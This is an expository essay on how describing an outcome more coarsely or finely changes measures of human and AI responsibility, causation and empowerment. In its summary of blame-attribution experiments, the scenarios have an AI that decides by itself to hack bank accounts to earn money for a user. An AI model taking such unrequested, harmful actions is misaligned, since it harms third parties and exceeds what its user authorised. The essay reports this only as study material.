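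The outcome variable in this demonstration has only two values, engaged or not engaged. Suppose the operator's share of that decision is 20%, the system engages half of all objects, and the software picks one of four flight paths equally often for each engagement. Counting the flight path as part of the result raises the total from 1 bit to 2 but adds nothing to the operator's part. The operator's share therefore halves to 10%, although the operator has made the same decisions.

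*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, an operator can flush the tank with detergent or go and check it. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, and operators estimated that their own impression of a tank is right 90% of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary check costs about 750. Even an operator who thinks the tank holds milk should flush it, because the chance that it is empty is still 99.775%. The expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking.

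An operator who follows this strategy always does what the alert indicates, so the alert leaves no uncertainty about the action and the operator's share is zero. Douer and colleagues described to the factory's staff a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief and the quality manager gave similar ratings. Only five people took part, one from each of five jobs. Their disagreement with the model is understandable, because the model averages over all alerts, while the supervisor was judging one occasion, on which checking the tank would have saved the milk.

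The result of zero also depends on the choice of Z, which here is the operator's action, flushing or not flushing. Douer and colleagues do not calculate a share for whether the milk is ruined, but it can be calculated from their figures. If half of the sensor's indications are alerts and the operator obeys every one, the ResQu formula puts the operator's share at about 93%. The operator behaves the same way in both calculations, but the share rises because the alert does not reveal whether the sensor is faulty, and the formula attributes to the person everything that the automation's variables leave unexplained. The formula is therefore safe to use only when Z is the operator's action, before chance events outside the system can affect the result.

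ResQu needs probability distributions, which a single accident does not supply. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers three measures for past events. The first, for repeated events, applies the original formula to the recorded frequencies. The second, for a single event, compares three estimates of the situation: one from the system's information alone, one from the human's alone, and one that combines the two. The closer the combined estimate is to the human's own, the larger the human's share. The third measure is how reasonable the human's action was, given the combined estimate.

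In one example, a warning system reports a signal. That report alone implies a 72% chance that a signal is present. The human's observation alone implies a 1% chance, and the combined estimate is 8%. The human therefore supplied 79% of the information behind the decision. The human rejected the warning, which was fully reasonable but turned out to be wrong. The 79% is a share of an estimate, not of the action or the loss that followed, so it can't be compared directly with the shares in the weapon example.

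### When the choices interact

The two share formulas disagree when the effect of one actor's choice depends on the other's. Suppose a human adds 0 or 10 to a total that starts at zero, and an AI adds 0, 1, 2 or 3, with every option equally likely and the choices independent. The eight possible sums are 0 to 3 and 10 to 13. Douer and Meyer define a share only for the human, but swapping the roles in their formula gives one for the AI as well:

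| Outcome variable | Total (bits) | Human (bits) | AI (bits) | Shares by influence (human, AI) | ResQu shares (human, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33%, 67% | 33%, 67% |
| At least 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Last digit at least 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| At least 12 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 38%, 38% | 62%, 62% |

The last three variables are yes-or-no questions about the same sum. Whether it is at least 10 depends only on the human, and whether its last digit is at least 2 depends only on the AI. Whether it is at least 12 depends on both, because the human has to add 10 and the AI has to add 2 or 3.

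The chance of reaching 12 is one quarter, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the human adds 0, the total cannot reach 12. If the human adds 10, the AI's choice decides the result, with an even chance of reaching 12. Knowing the human's choice therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so the human's influence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The AI's influence is the same, because half of its options rule out reaching 12 and the other half leave an even chance.

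The two influences add up to 0.62 bits, which is 0.19 less than the total. ResQu instead credits each actor with the 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome that remain once the other's choice is known. Those add up to 1 bit, or 0.19 more than the total, so the shares add up to about 123%. The first formula leaves out the 0.19 bits that the two actors determine only jointly, and ResQu counts them twice.

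At the journal, the two measures differ most when the outcome is whether the tone suits the verdict. Each actor's share by influence is 0%, but ResQu gives each actor 100%, because someone who knows only the verdict or only the wording is still completely uncertain whether they match.

Chodrow notes that learning one variable can either raise or lower the value of learning another. Knowing what the AI added raises the value of knowing what the human added from 0.31 bits to 0.5. At the cheese factory, once the alert is known, the operator's action adds no information about whether a flush took place, because the operator always obeys the alert. Either the alert or the action alone would reveal the outcome, so each accounts for 100% of it by mutual information but 0% by ResQu.

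Averaging the two formulas is one way to make the two shares add up to 100%. Each actor then gets half the credit for whether the sum is at least 12. But each also gets half the credit for whether the tone suits the verdict, which hides that neither has any influence over it alone. A single percentage for each actor can't show how much of the result depended on the combination.

### Empowerment and its sensor

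All of these figures depend on how often the actors choose each option, which is why an editor who approves 99 submissions in 100 has so little influence over the verdict. Empowerment avoids this by measuring the greatest influence the actor could have with any mix of choices. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

𝔈 = max I(S; A)

where A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors later register, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for A. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity, the number of bits that a noisy line can reliably carry. In Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, the same researchers stress that it concerns what an agent could do, not what it actually does. The editor's empowerment over the verdict is 1 bit, however rarely the editor rejects anything.

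When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can cause. For a given verdict, the AI can produce eight texts, so its empowerment is 3 bits over the exact text, 1 bit over the tone and 0 over the verdict.

The maximum is only over the agent's own choices, so empowerment still depends on what the others do. If the AI picks its wording at random, the editor has no empowerment over whether the tone suits the verdict, but has 1 bit if they know the wording in advance. Salge and colleagues give the general result that average empowerment is at least as high for an agent that can tell which state the world is in as for one that cannot. In the addition example, the human's empowerment over whether the sum reaches 12 is 0.32 bits if the AI chooses at random, only slightly more than the 0.31 bits of influence above. The human would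 reach 0.32 bits by adding 10 two-fifths of the time.

The sensor S is an outcome variable, and changing it can change where an agent has the most power. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues in which an agent is on a grid with a box in the middle. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay still, and its empowerment is calculated over five steps. If it can push the box but its sensor records only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If the sensor also records the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box. The agent's available actions are the same, but its sensor now distinguishes results that it previously recorded as identical. If the box is fixed in place, sensing it doesn't change the agent's empowerment.

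A sensor can also be too fine to be useful. Suppose it records every action the agent has taken. Each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions gives a different reading, so the agent's empowerment is about 11.6 bits wherever it stands, even if it is trapped in a corner. With a sensor that records only the final position, empowerment in one maze ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 reachable positions.

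Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, shows that if one variable is a function of another, an agent's empowerment over the coarser variable is lower than its empowerment over the finer one by at most the greatest uncertainty about the finer variable that could remain once the coarser one is known. For a fixed verdict, replacing the exact text with the verdict as the outcome could lower the AI's empowerment by up to 3 bits, and it does lower it by exactly 3. For a fixed wording, the verdict reveals the text, so the editor's empowerment stays the same. Csaky also shows that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment over something irrelevant to its task while learning nothing about what matters to the task, like a robot that controls a light switch but can't tell whether a latch is closed.

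Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make the choice of sensor explicit for several agents at once. They write an agent's future state as a list of numbers X, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and multiply it by a sensor matrix C. The agent's empowerment then concerns only Y = CX. The other agents' actions count as noise, and each agent has a limited amount of power to spend on its own. For a single sensed number, their formula reduces to

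𝔈 = ½ log₂(1 + P / (N + Q))

where P is the variance that the agent can produce in Y, N is the sensor's own noise, and Q is the variance that the other agents produce.

Suppose two agents push the same cart, one along the north–south line and the other along the east–west line. Each can produce a variance of 3 in its own direction, and the sensor noise has a variance of 1. The sensor then determines which agent has the power:

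| Sensor matrix C | What it senses | North–south agent | East–west agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 0) | North–south position | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (0 1) | East–west position | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (1 1) | The sum of the two | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Identity matrix | Both, separately | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Each agent has less empowerment when the sensor adds the two positions together, because the other agent's pushes obscure its own. Sensor noise also acts like granularity, since a noisier sensor can't distinguish results that are close together. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises the north–south agent's empowerment over its own direction from 1 bit to about 1.85.

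Shah and colleagues tested what agents do when each acts to increase its own empowerment. In one experiment, an elastic tendon linked two pendulums, and each agent's sensor recorded only its own pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other back. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright, though usually with less empowerment than a dominant agent had. When one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, as some researchers propose AI systems should do for humans, the other could get upright with less strength than it otherwise needed.

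In a simulated flock of 125 agents, where each agent's sensor recorded only its own heading, the agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that tried to keep as many different future views open as possible had formed a single, aligned flock. Shah and colleagues argue from this contrast that the choice of sensor matters. But the earlier agents also had different actions and a different objective, so the contrast does not isolate the sensor's effect. A direct test would rerun the same flock with a matrix C that selects each agent's position instead of its heading.

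## Causing a particular event under finer and coarser descriptions

Influence measured in bits is an average, but courts and historians usually want to know who caused a particular past event. The simple test from earlier is whether the event would have happened without a given action.

Under this test, describing the result in more detail can add causes but can't remove any. If the editor made a difference to whether the notice was a rejection, the editor also made a difference to which exact text appeared, because no text is both a rejection and an approval. The reverse doesn't hold, since the AI made a difference to the exact text but not to the verdict. The rule fails for some of the more elaborate tests philosophers have devised to handle backup causes.

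### Backup causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the version of the test that David Lewis published in 1973. One event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires and kills the dictator, and B, who sees A pull the trigger, holds fire. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death doesn't depend on A's action, even though A plainly caused it.

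Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has already decided not to fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A's firing. No such chain connects B to the death.

This solution fails if the backup is still waiting to act when the effect happens. Suppose the journal runs a second program that rejects any submission without a decision by noon, and the editor rejects a paper at 11.55. If any step between the editor's decision and the notice had not occurred, the program would have rejected the paper at noon. So no chain of dependence connects the editor's decision to the fact that the author got a rejection that day.

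*Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000) discusses a case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's rock then flies through the place where the bottle had been. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Only Suzy's throw seems to be a cause here, whereas it is reasonable to call both throws causes in the earlier example, where two rocks hit a window together.

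### Making the event fragile

One reply is that without Suzy the bottle would have shattered in a slightly different way, so that particular shattering did depend on her. Lewis thinks this kind of reply is sometimes right. Everyone dies eventually, but hanging still caused the death of the outlaw Ned Kelly, because otherwise he would have died a different death. The reply replaces a coarse outcome, that Kelly died at some time, with a finer one that includes when and how he died.

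Philosophers call an event fragile if it could not have happened even slightly later or differently. Lewis objects that people don't normally treat events as fragile. They say that a shattering could have happened a little later, which implies that a slight delay would not have made it a different event.

Treating events as fragile also makes far too many things count as causes. If poison acts more slowly on a full stomach, the exact time of the victim's death depends on dinner as well as on the poison. The gravity of a distant planet slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and therefore the shattering, as does the gravity of Billy's rock. If we describe the shattering finely enough, almost everything that came before it is a cause, including the backup that the finer description was meant to rule out.

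If the outcome is the minute at which the journal's notice went out, only the editor appears to control it. If the outcome is the microsecond, anyone who slowed the server by downloading an article at 11.55 also appears to have some control over it.

Lewis suggests that we can usually neglect such tiny differences, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. However, Suzy's throw may also make only a tiny difference if Billy's rock is almost identical and just behind hers. Lewis replies that her throw could still make a much larger difference than his. This reply is plausible, but it makes causation a matter of degree, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to decide how small a difference to ignore.

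The philosopher L. A. Paul had proposed refining the test for dependence instead of the description of the event. Under this test, an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Lewis extends the test to effects that would have happened earlier or in a different manner.

Lewis introduces alterations to avoid deciding how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. An alteration of an event is either a very fragile version of it or a very fragile alternative that resembles it, and Lewis declines to say which alterations are versions and which are alternatives. We can think of the alterations as the cells of a very fine outcome variable. Lewis refuses to merge them into two cells, one where the event happened and one where it didn't.

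### Causation as influence

In Lewis's later theory, an event C influences an event E if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from what actually happened, would have led to a range of alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. Influence in this sense is a pattern of dependence on a single occasion, and unlike the measure in bits, it needs no probabilities.

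If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Suzy's throw is therefore much more of a cause than Billy's, even if the bottle would have shattered in nearly the same way if she hadn't thrown.

The theory also covers cases in which nothing interrupts the backup. For example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. They would also have advanced if only one of the officers had shouted. But the soldiers must obey the higher-ranking officer if the orders conflict, so they would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

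We can resolve the soldiers' case without describing the outcome in more detail. Even if we record only whether they advanced, the major's order makes a difference once we compare it with "Retreat!" as well as with silence. Similarly, the editor who rejected a paper at 11.55 influenced the verdict as well as its timing. If the editor had approved the paper, the backup program would not have acted at noon, and the author would have received an approval. Reprogramming the backup to approve papers at noon would have affected neither the verdict nor its timing, because the editor had already decided.

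Merging outcomes can remove influence in Lewis's sense but can't create it, because alternatives that lead to the same detailed result also lead to the same coarse one. A sufficiently powerful backup can also remove influence. Lewis discusses an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones seems unlikely to do so. Jones behaves that way without being manipulated. No change to Jones's initial brain state would have changed the behaviour, so that state didn't influence it.

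Lewis still wants to count the initial brain state as a cause, so he brings back the idea of a chain. The initial state influences a later situation, made up of Jones's brain state at that point and the neuroscientist's decision not to intervene. That situation influences the behaviour, because by then it is too late for the neuroscientist to correct a change. Lewis defines a cause as anything connected to the effect by a chain of influence.

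Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Causation, influence, and effluence* that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one case, Pam presses a button and Vic dies of electrocution. Pam's action was obviously the cause, since a detective would cite it to explain the death and a judge would blame her. But pressing the button harder or with a different finger usually makes no difference to the death, and if a backup is ready to act, Vic may die in the same way even if Pam doesn't press it.

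Lewis's poisoning example shows why influence might not be sufficient for causation. Many different dinner sizes could each change when and how the victim dies, yet most people would not call the dinner a cause of death. Lewis can say that the dinner is less of a cause than the poison, but then his theory needs a threshold for how much influence counts as causation.

Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, considers a counterexample by Ned Hall more damaging than Schaffer's because it contains no chain of influence that Lewis could use. If Jovanović is right, a finer description of the effect won't help, because Lewis's alterations are already extremely fine.

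### Causes relative to a model

Most philosophers who work on this problem now use causal models like the one for the gas grill. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2005) defines an actual cause relative to such a model, and Halpern published a simpler version of the definition in 2015. The repair described earlier is based on the 2015 version, and involves finding a smallest group of factors to change while holding chosen others at their actual values.

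Let S and B be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw and 0 if they don't. Let R record what happens to the bottle, with the equation

R = "early" if S = 1; "late" if S = 0 and B = 1; "intact" if S = B = 0

Suzy and Billy both throw, so the bottle shatters early. If the outcome is that the bottle shatters early, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, because changing S to 0 changes R to "late". Changing B to 0 makes no difference, and Billy's throw is not part of any smallest group.

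If we merge "early" and "late", the outcome is that the bottle shatters. Changing S or B alone doesn't prevent this, but changing both does. The two throws now form a smallest group, and each is part of the cause. Coarsening the outcome has made Billy a contributor, which could not happen under the simple test.

Adding variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, as Halpern and Pearl do, also excludes Billy while keeping the coarse outcome. Billy's rock hits only if he throws it and Suzy's rock doesn't hit first. In fact, Billy's rock didn't hit. If we keep that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is once again a cause by itself. We don't need to take away Billy's throw as well, so he drops out of the smallest group.

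These verdicts are only as reliable as the models that produce them. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that choosing variables is partly subjective but argue that some choices are worse than others. A model's equations should not imply anything false about what would happen under an intervention, and the values of different variables should not be logically related. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you would not have said "Hello" loudly if you had not said "Hello", but saying it did not cause you to say it loudly. Halpern and Hitchcock also want modellers to include only possibilities they take seriously, and to be suspicious of a verdict that changes when they add variables.

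By that last standard, the model without the hits is a poor guide to who shattered the bottle, because adding them changes whether Billy counts as a cause. But the standards don't determine how finely to describe the outcome. An acceptable model could include whether the bottle shattered, when it shattered or how many pieces it left. How much detail to include in the cause is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as proportionality.

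### Particular events and states of affairs

Philosophers of moral responsibility disagree about a similar choice of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) examines the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt invented the neuroscientist case as a counterexample to it.

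Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, gives a version in which a surgeon called Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Carter, the device will make Jones decide to vote for Reagan and do so. Jones votes for Reagan unprompted, and the device does nothing. Jones seems responsible for the vote, even though Jones could not have avoided voting for Reagan.

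Peter van Inwagen replied in 1978 that we should distinguish the particular event of Jones's vote from the state of affairs it brings about, namely that Jones votes for Reagan. In Fischer's account, the argument about the particular event runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a particular event only if they could have prevented it.
2. Events in two possible situations are the same event only if they have the same causes.
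3. Jones's own deliberation caused the actual vote. In the alternative situation, the device would have caused the vote.
4. The vote in the alternative situation would therefore have been a different event.
5. The actual event was therefore avoidable, and Jones can be responsible for it.

The argument about the state of affairs has a different form:

1. Jones is not responsible for the fact that either Jones votes for Reagan unaided or 2 + 2 = 4.
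2. If Jones were responsible for the fact that either Jones votes for Reagan unaided or the device makes Jones do so, it would be hard to see why Jones was not responsible for the fact about 2 + 2 as well.
3. Jones is therefore not responsible for the fact that one or other of those two kinds of vote takes place.
4. In the circumstances, this means that Jones is not responsible for the fact that Jones votes for Reagan.

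On this view, Jones is responsible for the event, which he could have avoided, but not for the state of affairs, which he could not have avoided, so there is no counterexample to the principle. The state of affairs is a coarse cell that contains both the unaided vote and the vote that the device would have produced. As in a Cartesian frame, the power to prevent one part of a cell doesn't guarantee the power to prevent the whole cell.

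Fischer doubts that events with different causes are always different events. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it would be odd to say that a different attack had taken place. Fischer also argues that Jones lacks the right kind of power over the particular event. In the alternative situation, the device takes over and something different happens, but Jones doesn't deliberately do anything else and isn't in control of what happens.

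That objection is a good reason to be careful with any outcome variable that records how a result came about. An unaided vote is, by definition, different from a vote produced by a device. If the description of the outcome mentions what an actor did, the actor will appear to have some power over the outcome whatever the backup does.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, apply the distinction to the consequences of actions. They argue that people can be responsible for a coarse outcome they could not have prevented. In their example, Sam decides to shoot a mayor, and Jack has secretly implanted a device that will make Sam do it if he wavers. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering. He could not have prevented the mayor's death, but he surely bears responsibility for it.

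In another case, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it onto a less populous part of the city but can't make it miss. If she does deflect it, she may be responsible for which part of the city it hits, but not for its hitting the city. Merging the parts of the city into a single outcome removes Joan's responsibility, whereas merging the two ways the mayor could have died doesn't remove Sam's.

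Fischer and Ravizza explain the difference by the sequence of events that actually led to the outcome. They require that the person's way of deciding be able to respond to reasons for acting differently. They also require that the outcome be sensitive to what the person does, assuming that any backup that was actually inactive stays inactive. If Sam had not fired and Jack's device had stayed off, the mayor would have lived. If Joan had done nothing, Elizabeth's missile would still have hit Washington, because it was already on its way.

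The editor who rejected the paper at 11.55 is in Sam's position, since the program that would have rejected it at noon never acted. The AI that chose the wording is in a position more like Joan's, since it determined what kind of rejection the author received but not whether the author received one.

Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the type of decision-making and the type of process the same as in the actual case. They admit that they have no explicit theory of what makes two processes the same type, and they rely on cases where the answer seems clear. Their verdicts therefore depend on how we classify the causes, even though the test doesn't require a fine description of the outcome.

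Van Inwagen has also defended the principle, quoted in Fischer's *Reply to van Inwagen*, that people are responsible for a fact only if they could once have acted so that it would not have been a fact. This principle has difficulty with another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, in which two assassins shoot a president at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If each assassin could use the other as an excuse, nobody would be responsible for the death.

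In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) now defends a less demanding principle, which requires only that the person could have acted differently on at least one occasion. The condition doesn't depend on the action's consequences, so describing them more coarsely doesn't affect whether someone meets it.

### The 2010 Russian heat wave

How a single event is described can matter just as much when the possible causes are not agents. In 2010, western Russia had its hottest July since at least 1880. *Was There a Basis for Anticipating the 2010 Russian Heat Wave?* (Dole et al., 2011) used observations and climate models to conclude that the intensity of the heat was mainly due to natural atmospheric variability, which had produced a long-lasting high-pressure system, and that human influence had not contributed substantially to its magnitude.

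Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, asked how likely a record was. They estimated that local warming had increased fivefold the number of July heat records expected in Moscow over the previous decade, so four out of every five expected records were due to the warming. They therefore put the probability that the 2010 record would not have happened without warming at about 80%, and said that this contradicted the findings of Dole and colleagues.

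Otto and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling Two Approaches to Attribution of the 2010 Russian Heat Wave*, found no real contradiction between the two approaches. They ran many simulations of the climate of the 1960s and the 2000s. A heat wave of this size occurred about once in 99 years in the earlier climate and once in 33 years in the later one. Warming had therefore roughly tripled the chance of such an event, even though most of the excess heat was natural.

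Warming can account for a small share of a hot month's excess temperature but most of the chance of such a month. As a simplified example, suppose July temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2°C, warming has raised the average by 1°C, and one July is 5°C hotter than the old average. Warming contributed 1°C of that excess, or 20%. But it also raised the chance of a July at least that hot from about 0.6% to 2.3%, so it accounts for about 73% of the current chance.

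Most of the gap between 20% and 73% arises because one calculation measures warming's contribution in degrees and the other measures it in probabilities. The outcome variables also differ, since one calculation uses the temperature and the other uses only whether it passed a threshold, but this matters less. In this example, warming makes even a July within a tenth of a degree of that temperature about three times as likely. Before attributing a disagreement to granularity, we need to check that both sides are measuring the same kind of contribution.

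### How people judge a human and an AI

Similar calculations can divide responsibility for an event between a person and a machine. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one simulation the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at one step. The researchers attributed 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. These percentages apply to whether the treatment succeeded, and they could be different if the outcome were how long the patient was ill.

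People don't necessarily make such calculations when they assign blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, the source of the earlier example of an AI instructing a person, reports five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. They read stories in which a user and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and judged how likely the outcome would have been without each of them.

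In the first experiment, 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI to make money and an AI that chose to do so by hacking. They gave the AI an average causality rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. The second experiment, for which the researchers recruited 159 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| Who decided what | User's causality rating | AI's causality rating |
|---|---|---|
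| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

When the user had chosen everything, participants thought the outcome was about as likely without the user (24.0) as without the AI (21.8), but they still rated the user about 20 points more causal. Their causal judgments therefore didn't simply follow the counterfactual test. Carro and Lagnado, who ran the experiments, suggest the participants were responding to intention and autonomy.

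Each of the other three experiments recruited 160 people. One was the role reversal described earlier, in which the AI gave the instructions and participants rated the person as more causal. When the researchers added the company that developed the AI, participants rated the company as highly causal. They rated the user as less causal than in the second experiment, but the AI about the same.

The last experiment split the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and an agentic tool, which carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the causality rating was 78.4 for the tool, 68.7 for the language model and 25.0 for the user. The user's rating was about half of the 50.9 in the second experiment. Differences between the participants could explain some of that drop, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, with average ages of 45 and 38.

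Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool also reduced its causality rating, from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, and the tool was rated almost as high as the undivided AI. The results show more clearly that the user seemed less of a cause when there were two other candidates.

Splitting the AI changes the list of actors but not the outcome, and where one agent ends and another begins is a separate problem. All five experiments used the same harm, hacked bank accounts and the resulting losses, so they can't show how the description of an outcome affects people's judgments. To test this directly, researchers could tell every participant the story in which the user asks for money and the AI decides to hack. They could then ask some participants who caused the user to end up with more money, and others who caused the bank's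 customers to lose theirs. If the description matters, participants asked about the gain should rate the user higher than those asked about the loss.

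## Choosing the outcome variable to fit a given cause

The ways of judging control described so far all start from an outcome variable already chosen. One way to choose it is to start with an actor's options and look for the description of the results that fits them best. Since the early 1990s, philosophers have studied the reverse question of how much detail to include when describing the cause of a given effect.

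### Causes in proportion to their effects

In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon has learned to peck at things of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that it pecked because the target was scarlet or because the target was red. Many philosophers prefer the second answer, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. In Yablo's terms, red is proportional to the pecking, meaning neither too specific nor too general.

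*Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the subject, sets out Yablo's definition of a proportional cause as one that is enough for the effect and that the effect requires. One cause screens off a more specific one if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A cause is enough for an effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself, and an effect requires a cause if no more general version screens that cause off. Red screens off scarlet, because a red target that wasn't scarlet would still have made the pigeon peck, so the pecking doesn't require scarlet. "Coloured" isn't enough, because the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue target.

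Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a cause that is out of proportion to its effect. Some think it is false that scarlet caused the pecking, some think it is true but explains less, and some think it is only misleading to say. Eberhardt and colleagues attribute the first view to Yablo, but the survey calls this a mistake and quotes his much weaker remark that "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred".

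Eberhardt and colleagues reject the first view because it can give unhelpful answers when we start from the cause. Suppose we know how to serve scarlet food and want to know what it does to the pigeon. If only proportional causes had effects, the answer might be "nothing", since scarlet is more specific than pecking requires. It is much more useful to know that the pigeon will peck.

### Sorting by intervention

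Yablo's definition assumes that a cause either produces its effect or doesn't. Many causes only change probabilities, and the detailed descriptions may number in the millions, like the possible patterns of pixels in an image. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, gave a rule for such cases. Two images i₁ and i₂ belong together if showing either one gives the same probabilities for the behaviour T that we want to explain:

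i₁ ~ i₂ if and only if P(T | do(i₁)) = P(T | do(i₂))

The pigeon pecks with probability 1 at every shade of red and probability 0 at every other shade, so the rule sorts the shades into red and non-red.

The rule compares interventions because correlations can mislead. In an example from the same paper, a hidden factor puts vertical bars into images and also makes the behaviour more likely, while horizontal bars make the behaviour more likely directly. Both kinds of bar help predict the behaviour, but adding a vertical bar by hand does not change how likely the behaviour is. Chalupka and colleagues also prove that, apart from a vanishingly small set of exceptions, images that predict the behaviour equally well have the same effect on it. A researcher can therefore use observations to sort the images into groups, then experiment on one image from each.

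Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, added a matching rule for effects. Two detailed results j₁ and j₂ belong together if they are equally likely under every intervention:

j₁ ~ j₂ if and only if P(j₁ | do(i)) = P(j₂ | do(i)) for every i

They tested both rules on 100 simulated neurons. An image with a horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and an image with a vertical bar makes the same half fire in a 30-hertz rhythm with the same probability. The other half fire in a separate rhythm half the time, whatever the image. Someone who sorted the recordings by how they looked would have separated those with this second rhythm from those without it. The researchers' algorithm, using 10,000 images and the responses to them, did not make this distinction and recovered the four effects built into the simulation: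 a pulse, a 30-hertz rhythm, both and neither.

### Effects on which a cause is definite

In the neuron experiment, the algorithm looked for the causes and effects together. Eberhardt and colleagues ask what to do when the cause variable is fixed in advance. We can't always choose an effect to which the cause is proportional, because there may not be one. Suppose the cause variable has three values: scarlet, any other red and non-red. It isn't proportional to whether the pigeon pecks, because a variable with only red and non-red would explain the pecking just as well. The pigeon may do nothing else that depends on the shade.

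Their own answer relies on definite effects. A value of the cause variable usually covers many detailed states, as "red" covers many shades. The value has a definite effect on an outcome variable if all those states give the same probabilities for that variable. Red has a definite effect on pecking, but "coloured" doesn't, because the probability of a peck could be 1 or 0 depending on the colour. An instruction to raise someone's total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean raising either of two kinds that affect the heart differently.

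Eberhardt and colleagues allow only outcome variables on which every value of the cause has a definite effect, and among those they prefer the most fine-grained. They need this preference because merging outcomes never makes a definite effect indefinite. If two shades give every detailed outcome the same probability, they also give every merged outcome the same probability, since it is a sum of the detailed ones. Any coarser version of an allowed variable is therefore allowed too, including the useless one that puts every outcome in a single category. For example, the food's being scarlet has a definite effect both on whether the pigeon pecks it and on whether the pigeon touches it in any way. Pecking is the better choice because it is more specific.

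For causes, Chalupka and colleagues instead choose the coarsest variable with definite effects, because splitting a cause value never makes a definite effect indefinite. The two preferences tend to keep causes and effects at a similar level of detail. For example, a decision to raise an arm usually has a definite effect on whether the arm goes up, but not on the exact path of every particle in it.

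### Distinctions that the cause cannot affect

The finest admissible variable can still contain detail that has nothing to do with the cause. Eberhardt and colleagues give an example with three cause values and four results, where each row lists the probabilities that one cause value produces:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

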